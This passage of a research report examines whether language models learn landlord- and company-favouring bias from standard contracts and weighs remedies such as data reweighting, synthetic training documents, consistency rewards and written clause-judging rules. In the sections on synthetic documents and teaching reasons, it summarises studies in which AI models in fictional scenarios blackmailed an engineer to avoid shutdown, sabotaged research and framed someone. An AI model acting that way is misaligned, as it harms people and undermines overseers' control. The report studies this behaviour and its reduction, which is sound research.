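The most convincing test is to train copies of the same model on different text. Comparing existing models gives much weaker evidence, because they differ in many ways besides their training text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found different political leanings in different models and suggested that newer ones had absorbed more liberal views as web text replaced books. But it noted that human feedback in later training might explain part of the difference.

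Waight and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and relatively little Chinese in its training text. They gave copies of the model extra pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese web pages, excluding the other two sets

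Each copy then had the same English-language post-training. The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with those of the model without the extra pre-training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so some of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind. Without those two sets, the whole change could easily have been attributed to the scripted news. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

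This is good evidence that slanted text can change a model's opinions. Waight and colleagues argue that the same mechanism applies to any large institution, including a company, that can make a lot of text easily available. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that few others use. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found an extreme case of the last condition in Uyghur, where state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data.

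Standard contracts meet the first two conditions fairly well, and their wording is probably even more consistent than that of news. But English-language contracts don't meet the third, because tenants, courts and journalists also write about them in English. More importantly, scripted news praises the government, while a lease contains a liability clause without arguing that it is fair. A model would have to infer that the clause is reasonable from the fact that leases contain it, and the experiment on news doesn't show that models make this inference.

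Waight and colleagues also found signs of the effect in commercial models by asking the same questions in two languages. For questions about China, research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. Landlords and tenants write in different styles, so researchers could run a similar test within one language, asking about a clause once in the formal wording of a lease and once in the plain wording of an advice forum. If the formal version consistently produced answers more favourable to landlords, the model might be drawing on different parts of its training text for each style. It might instead be guessing who was asking, so both versions should state the asker's role.

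A direct experiment on contracts looks feasible, at least with small models. Wettig and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each, and each run took the equivalent of 183 hours on one advanced chip. They varied the mixture of page types to improve test scores, but others could use the same labels to vary only the legal notices. One model could train on 0.6% legal notices, or about 170 million tokens, a second on none, and a third on several times as many. Models this small score only a little over 30% on a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, so they would be better suited to completing clauses than to judging fairness.

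To test judgements of fairness, researchers could follow Waight and colleagues and give a larger model extra pre-training. One copy would train on private landlords' leases in Philadelphia, another on the city housing authority's leases, which have almost none of the four harsh clauses, and a third on ordinary web pages. All three would then have the same post-training and answer the same mirrored questions.

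We would expect the copy trained on private leases to write harsher leases. A higher skew score when it judged leases would be more informative, because that would show the model inferring what is acceptable from what is usual. The strongest result would be a higher skew score for kinds of contract that weren't in the extra training, such as gym memberships, since the model could not have copied that judgement from a lease.

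## How could training data, later training or instructions correct the bias?

Developers could change the text a model learns from, train the finished model further, or give it better instructions for contract questions. Instructions that include written rules for judging clauses have the most direct support, because researchers have tested them on real terms of service. But the errors those rules removed were mostly cases where the model had wrongly judged a clause against the company, and the evidence for the other remedies comes largely from studies of different biases. For any of these remedies, developers must also decide what the model should say in place of the usual term.

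### Choosing a target

A developer could aim for the most common term, the term the law supplies or the term both parties would accept. The theory of default rules explains why these differ. On one familiar view, courts should fill a gap in a contract with whatever most parties would have chosen, so that people don't have to write it down. If all default rules worked this way, and contracts reflected what both sides wanted, the three targets would be much the same.

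Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea of a penalty default rule in 1989. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that such a rule fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party doesn't want. That party then has an incentive to reveal information by writing a different term into the contract.

Suppose a state makes landlords liable for careless repairs unless the lease says otherwise. A landlord who dislikes this rule has to put a disclaimer in the lease, where the tenant can at least see it. Most leases might then contain the disclaimer, but neither the disclaimer nor the rule would show what tenants wanted. Boardman adds that scholars disagree about which rules, if any, are penalty defaults, so penalty defaults may explain few of the differences between law and practice. Massachusetts goes further than a default rule, since *Section 15*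 applies whatever the lease contains.

The law is also an incomplete target. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, write that judges have developed only a small set of default rules for commercial contracts, because a rule that many parties will accept has to suit very different trades. Under the market damages rule, for example, if a seller fails to deliver goods priced at $10,000 and the market price is now $12,000, the buyer gets $2,000. The court doesn't need to know anything else about the trade. Few rules that general could help a model decide how long a gym should let members freeze their membership.

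Aiming for terms both parties would accept sounds fairest, and sometimes it is clear what those terms are. Suppose a landlord can fix a leak for $100, and leaving it would cost the tenant $300. If the landlord is liable, makes the repair and adds $150 to the year's rent, the landlord gains $50 and the tenant gains $150. Both should prefer that lease to one that disclaims the landlord's liability and leaves the leak unrepaired.

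Other terms only divide money between the parties. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) argues that no single price is best for both sides together, so a court that wants to reproduce their bargain must consider who had more power. If a landlord would take $1,400 a month and a tenant would pay up to $1,700, both would accept any rent in between, but a tenant who urgently needs a home might have agreed to $1,680. Ben-Shahar explores filling gaps in contracts in favour of the stronger party. A chatbot that did this would usually favour the repeat player, much like one that copied the usual term.

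Stone's *Democratic Defaults* proposes neutral benchmarks that help the parties decide how to fill a gap in their contract and ensure a reasonably just result if they can't agree. A chatbot could similarly suggest $1,550 as a starting point and explain that it is halfway. The developer would then have to take a position on fairness, which can't be drawn entirely from contracts or statutes.

### The case for an accurate picture of the market

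A model's knowledge of which terms are common can help consumers, which is a good argument against correcting it. Arbel (2022) lists comparison with the market among the main benefits of AI "smart readers", which explain contracts to consumers. A tenant who learns that a $300 cleaning fee is unusual can look elsewhere or ask the landlord to drop it. Arbel suggests that companies might start to compete on contract terms if even a modest number of customers used such tools.

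Knowing that a bad term is common also helps. A tenant who hears that most local landlords charge a holdover penalty will know that moving to another flat probably won't avoid it. If developers trained a model to call such clauses rare, even with good intentions, it would give tenants false advice.

Arbel also warns that people may comply with unenforceable terms if these tools don't point them out. The best solution is probably to leave the model's prediction alone and correct what it infers from it. The model can tell the tenant with the fallen ceiling that the clause is both common and void. It should rely on the law when someone asks whether a clause binds them, and on something closer to Stone's benchmark when someone asks for a balanced lease.

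The table shows how directly the evidence for each remedy applies to contracts.

| Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|
| Written decision rules | Tested on clauses from terms of service |
| Supplying the governing law | Inferred from tests of contract reading and of tenants' decisions |
| Asking who the user is | Inferred from tests of how answers vary with the user |
| Removing near-duplicates | Inferred from how training works |
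| Labelling documents by drafter | Inferred from a test that changed an AI character's name |
| Reweighting and adding text | Inferred from work on test scores and political news |
| Synthetic documents and teaching reasons | Inferred from tests for blackmail and sabotage |
| Rewarding consistent answers | Inferred from gendered questions about jobs and money |

### Changing the mix of contracts

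**Removing near-duplicates.** Two tenants' copies of the same form are rarely identical, because the names, addresses and rents differ. A developer can still detect the match by breaking each document into overlapping five-word sequences and measuring the percentage that two documents share. Suppose two leases each have 1,000 distinct sequences, and the tenants' details change 50 of them. The leases then share 950 of 1,050 distinct sequences, or about 90%, so a filter that allows at most 80% overlap would keep only one copy.

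Removing near-duplicates stops a popular form from counting thousands of times, but it can also discard versions with important differences. Adding "unless caused by the landlord's negligence" to a lease changes only about a dozen sequences, so the two versions are about 99% alike, and the filter would keep one of them more or less by chance. The training data could lose the only copy that protects the tenant, along with the information about how common each version is.

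Filtering costs little compared with training, and developers already do a lot of it, but it is doubtful that it reduces bias. The training collections that Ceron and colleagues compared had almost the same political slant, which suggests that the usual ways developers clean data may not change the slant much.

**Reweighting.** A developer can also make some documents count more in training. Take the earlier collection in which 72 of 90 company-drafted contracts, and one of ten from the customer's side, let the company change the terms on its own. If each customer-side contract counts w times, the model should expect the term with this probability:

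*Expected share = (72 + w) ÷ (90 + 10w)*

With no reweighting, the share is 73%. It falls to 62.5% when w is 3 and to 45% when w is 9, which gives both sides equal weight. But at w = 9 the model trains on the same ten contracts nine times each and may memorise them. It also learns the wrong frequency for the term, which appears in 73% of contracts on the market. Wettig and colleagues (2025) showed that developers can adjust the mix of page types to improve test scores, but they weren't trying to change a model's opinions.

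A label such as "drafted by the landlord" at the top of each lease would let the model learn each side's drafting habits separately. Unlike reweighting, labelling doesn't distort the market information in the data. Users or developers could then ask the model for a particular side's draft.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes this more plausible. They tested older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in fictional scenarios where an AI could act unethically, such as by sabotaging research. Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. A label can therefore affect which learned behaviour appears, although naming a character is very different from identifying who wrote a lease.

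The labels would be hard to get right. A lease from a commercial publisher may look neutral even though the publisher sells mainly to landlords. Identifying whose interests a form serves is probably also harder than recognising a legal notice, and the classifier used by Wettig and colleagues was imperfect even at that. There are few neutral contracts to learn from, so a model asked for a "neutral" lease might produce a landlord's lease labelled as neutral.

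**Adding text from the other side.** Tenants' guides, statutes and court decisions connect a clause with the reasons it may be void. In an experiment by Waight and colleagues, a few thousand scripted news articles were enough to shift a model's answers, which is the best evidence that a modest amount of text can matter. The experiment created a slant, whereas a developer would be trying to offset one, but the mechanism should be similar. Collecting a few thousand guides would cost little. The main risk is overcorrection. A model that learned too much from campaigning material might tell tenants that every harsh clause is void. Some harsh clauses are lawful, including most of Philadelphia's notice waivers, and a tenant who ignored one could lose time in an eviction case.

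### Writing documents for the model to learn from

If suitable training text doesn't exist, another model can write it. Kutasov and colleagues did this to reduce misbehaviour, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, in their fictional scenarios. They concluded that Claude's post-training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with little about acting independently. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to rely on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, which probably included a good deal of science fiction.

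This resembles the hypothesis about contracts. If post-training rarely covers leases, a model may fall back on the leases it saw in pre-training.

To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act, along with stories about AIs behaving well. They trained the base model on this material and then taught it to chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers.

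Documents also taught facts about the constitution better than question-and-answer examples did. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while training on invented chat answers may teach them to make things up. For contracts, this favours writing realistic guides, case notes and annotated leases over thousands of question-and-answer examples about void clauses.

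Kutasov and colleagues used tens of millions of tokens, which is far less than pre-training uses but far too much for lawyers to write or check line by line. Errors in legal material would matter more than errors in stories about a well-behaved AI. A model could learn the wrong rule thoroughly from a synthetic guide that applied Massachusetts law to Pennsylvania, and someone would have to update the material whenever a legislature changed the law.

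### Rewarding the same answer to the same question

Later training can also reward a model for answering consistently when only the wording or the user changes. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried this on a small Llama model with one billion parameters. They used male and female versions of questions about jobs and investments. In one example, the user adds "I am a boy" or "I am a girl" to a question about colleges.

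Group relative policy optimization scores several answers to related prompts and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose a model answers a question about the liability clause three times for a tenant and three times for a landlord. Four answers correctly call the clause void in Massachusetts and score 1, while two call it valid and score 0. The average score is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer about 0.71 and each wrong one about −1.41. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

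Prabhune and colleagues rewarded answers with high entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are, and pairs of answers with similar entropy. They didn't score whether the answers were right. The table shows each group's average entropy and the p-value for the difference.

| Questions | Training | Male version | Female version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Before | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
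| Jobs | After | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments | Before | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments | After | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training. Of the 51 individual questions, three showed a significant difference before training and two did afterwards, but chance alone would produce two or three in 51 tests at the usual threshold.

Entropy is also the wrong measure for legal advice. "The landlord must pay the tenant" and "The tenant must pay the landlord" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy. A model could give one answer to every landlord and the other to every tenant and still score as perfectly consistent. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not capture everything users mean by consistency.

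Even with a better measure of agreement, rewarding consistency alone could make matters worse for tenants, so the reward has to include correctness too. The model in the earlier example sides with landlords in 80% of disputes when a landlord asks and 50% when a tenant asks, although the law favours each side half the time. Training it only for consistency might bring both figures to 65%. Its answers would no longer depend on who asked, but tenants, who had been getting the right share of favourable answers, would now get too few.

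Mirrored clauses need even more care, because rewarding identical ratings would train the model to get one version wrong wherever the law treats the two differently. The reward could instead use the legal adjustment in the skew score, so that the model's ratings differ by as much as lawyers think they should. The lawyers' judgements would be the main expense, since the training itself took only 250 steps on a very small model.

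### Teaching reasons as well as answers

A more obvious approach is to train a model on examples like the ones it gets wrong. Kutasov and colleagues tried this first, using about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in situations that encouraged misbehaviour, similar to those in their tests. It helped surprisingly little. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

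| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar cases, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with better explanations | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The AI behaved well in all these examples, so most of the difference came from the explanations. In the last row, the user rather than the AI faces the temptation. The user asks for help with a difficult decision, and the AI gives careful advice. Training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar cases, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

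For contracts, training on similar cases would mean thousands of questions about lease clauses, each answered "void" or "valid". Training on reasons would add that a landlord's lawyer probably chose the wording, that courts don't enforce a clause just because it is common, and that whether a clause is valid depends on the state. The equivalent of the last row might be advice about other situations where people confuse usual with acceptable, such as when a manager wants to skip a safety check because competitors do.

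The comparison has limits, because a model can recognise that blackmail is wrong without any legal knowledge, but it cannot learn that Massachusetts has *Section 15* by reasoning about fairness. The quality of the written answers also mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to follow its constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%. A model that confuses common terms with fair ones might repeat that mistake in any contract advice it rewrote, so lawyers would need to check at least a sample.

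In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging view from within Anthropic, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, whose main experiments used older and smaller models. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on cases close to the test. They describe their better results as evidence about particular tests, without ruling out misbehaviour elsewhere.

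For contracts, Lindsey's statement is the safer starting assumption. A developer who trained a model on questions about leases should expect better answers about leases and check everything else, including employment agreements and insurance policies. It would also be useful to check the model's drafting, since it might learn to call the liability clause void and still put it in the next lease it writes. Training on the test questions themselves would be the worst option, because the score would improve even if the bias remained elsewhere.

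Training a model out of the bias may be easier than building a good benchmark for it, which would need mirrored contract questions with answers that lawyers agree on. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own to improve models on public benchmarks for ten types of failure, and succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic didn't test whether the gains lasted through extensive later training on other tasks, and the method may not work as well for legal advice.

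### Written rules for judging clauses

Instructions are easier to change than training, and Badhe and Tiwari tested one kind on contracts. They gave a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a written policy based on the EU's unfair terms directive and asked it to classify clauses from the CLAUDETTE collection. Then they added a "decision playbook" of 11 short rules for difficult cases.

A larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote the rules based on the smaller model's mistakes on 480 labelled clauses. For each topic, the small model first checks the exception rules, which cover cases such as a clause that merely describes what the service covers. If none fits, it checks the rules for unfair clauses, such as those that exclude the company's liability. Every rule lists when not to apply it. The small model's answer includes the rule it used, so the researchers could count how many errors each rule fixed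 and caused. They kept the reliable rules, and the larger model revised the rest.

The order matters because corrections can cause new errors. In a test on hate speech, a plain list of rules fixed 89 mistakes and introduced 96, while the playbook fixed 79 and introduced 37.

On 350 contract clauses the model hadn't seen, accuracy rose from 75% to 86%. The model corrected 46 errors and made nine new ones. The following counts, which match the published scores, show which side the remaining errors favoured.

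| Error | Policy alone | With the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Fair clauses called unfair | 74 of 179 (41%) | 33 of 179 (18%) |
| Unfair clauses called fair | 9 of 171 (5%) | 16 of 171 (9%) |

The playbook removed 41 false alarms, more than halving the errors against companies, but added seven misses, nearly doubling the errors in their favour. This is an improvement if the aim is accuracy, and fewer false alarms make the true alarms easier to notice. But the model wasn't siding with companies before it had the playbook, so the experiment doesn't show that a playbook can correct a bias towards them. A tenant may also care more about the extra misses than the false alarms that disappeared.

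The same method can also help when a model misses violations. In a test on implied prejudice, where the model mostly missed them, the method produced more rules for spotting violations, and accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. This time one kind of false alarm increased, from two to five of 27 harmless posts. A developer who wanted to protect tenants could therefore penalise missed clauses more heavily and accept some extra warnings.

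Rules learned from labels also reflect the labellers' opinions. Under one rule, a clause is unfair if it limits the company's liability for damages, unless the clause only disclaims accuracy or uninterrupted service. Many consumer advocates would object to that exception, but they can find it and argue about it, which is much harder with something a model has learned from a billion words of contracts.

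The playbooks add only about 550 to 700 tokens to each request, but getting reliable labels takes more work. Badhe and Tiwari used 680 labelled examples to write and select the contract rules. A playbook also worked with other models on hate speech, the only task on which they tested this. A playbook for leases would also need separate rules for each state.

### One tenant's question, before and after

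Suppose the Massachusetts tenant pastes in the liability clause and asks only whether it is reasonable. The table shows how three changes to the chatbot's instructions could improve the answer. This is an illustration, not a test result.

| Stage | What the chatbot has to work with | What it can tell the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The clause | Clauses like this are common in leases |
| It asks about the user and the facts | The user rents in Massachusetts, and the landlord ignored a leak for a month | Whether the clause applies depends on Massachusetts law |
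| It looks up the law | *Section 15* | The clause can't protect the landlord from a claim for negligence |
| It follows a written rule | An instruction to say whether a clause is binding before saying whether it is common | The clause is void here, though common, and the tenant may have a claim |

Asking about the user's role is the easiest change, but a chatbot told that the user is a tenant may say what a tenant wants to hear. The instructions should therefore tell the chatbot to use the person's role to choose practical advice, such as keeping photographs and writing to the landlord, and to use the location and facts to determine the law. When someone requests a lease, the chatbot could ask "Are you the landlord, the tenant or both?" instead of assuming the user is the landlord.

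Looking up the law addresses the biggest gap in the original answer. The chatbot searches a collection of statutes and adds the relevant passage to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Indirect evidence suggests this should help. GPT-3 did better on Kolt's questions when it could read the contract, and Furth-Matzkin's tenants made better decisions once they knew the law. But the search could return another state's statute, or a landlords' association page that leaves out the tenant's rights. Prabhune and colleagues point out that models can answer equivalent questions differently even when they retrieve the same documents.

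The written rule addresses the inference that a usual term is reasonable. It needs an exception like those in the playbooks, because *Section 15* concerns the landlord's negligence or other misconduct. If a neighbour's burst washing machine had damaged the ceiling through no fault of the landlord, the tenant might have no claim against the landlord. Even after a month's delay, the tenant would probably have to show that the landlord knew about the leak, so a good answer would ask how and when the tenant reported it.

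If the landlord asks about the same clause, the chatbot should reach the same conclusion about the law. It would then advise the landlord to remove the clause from the lease and fix the roof.
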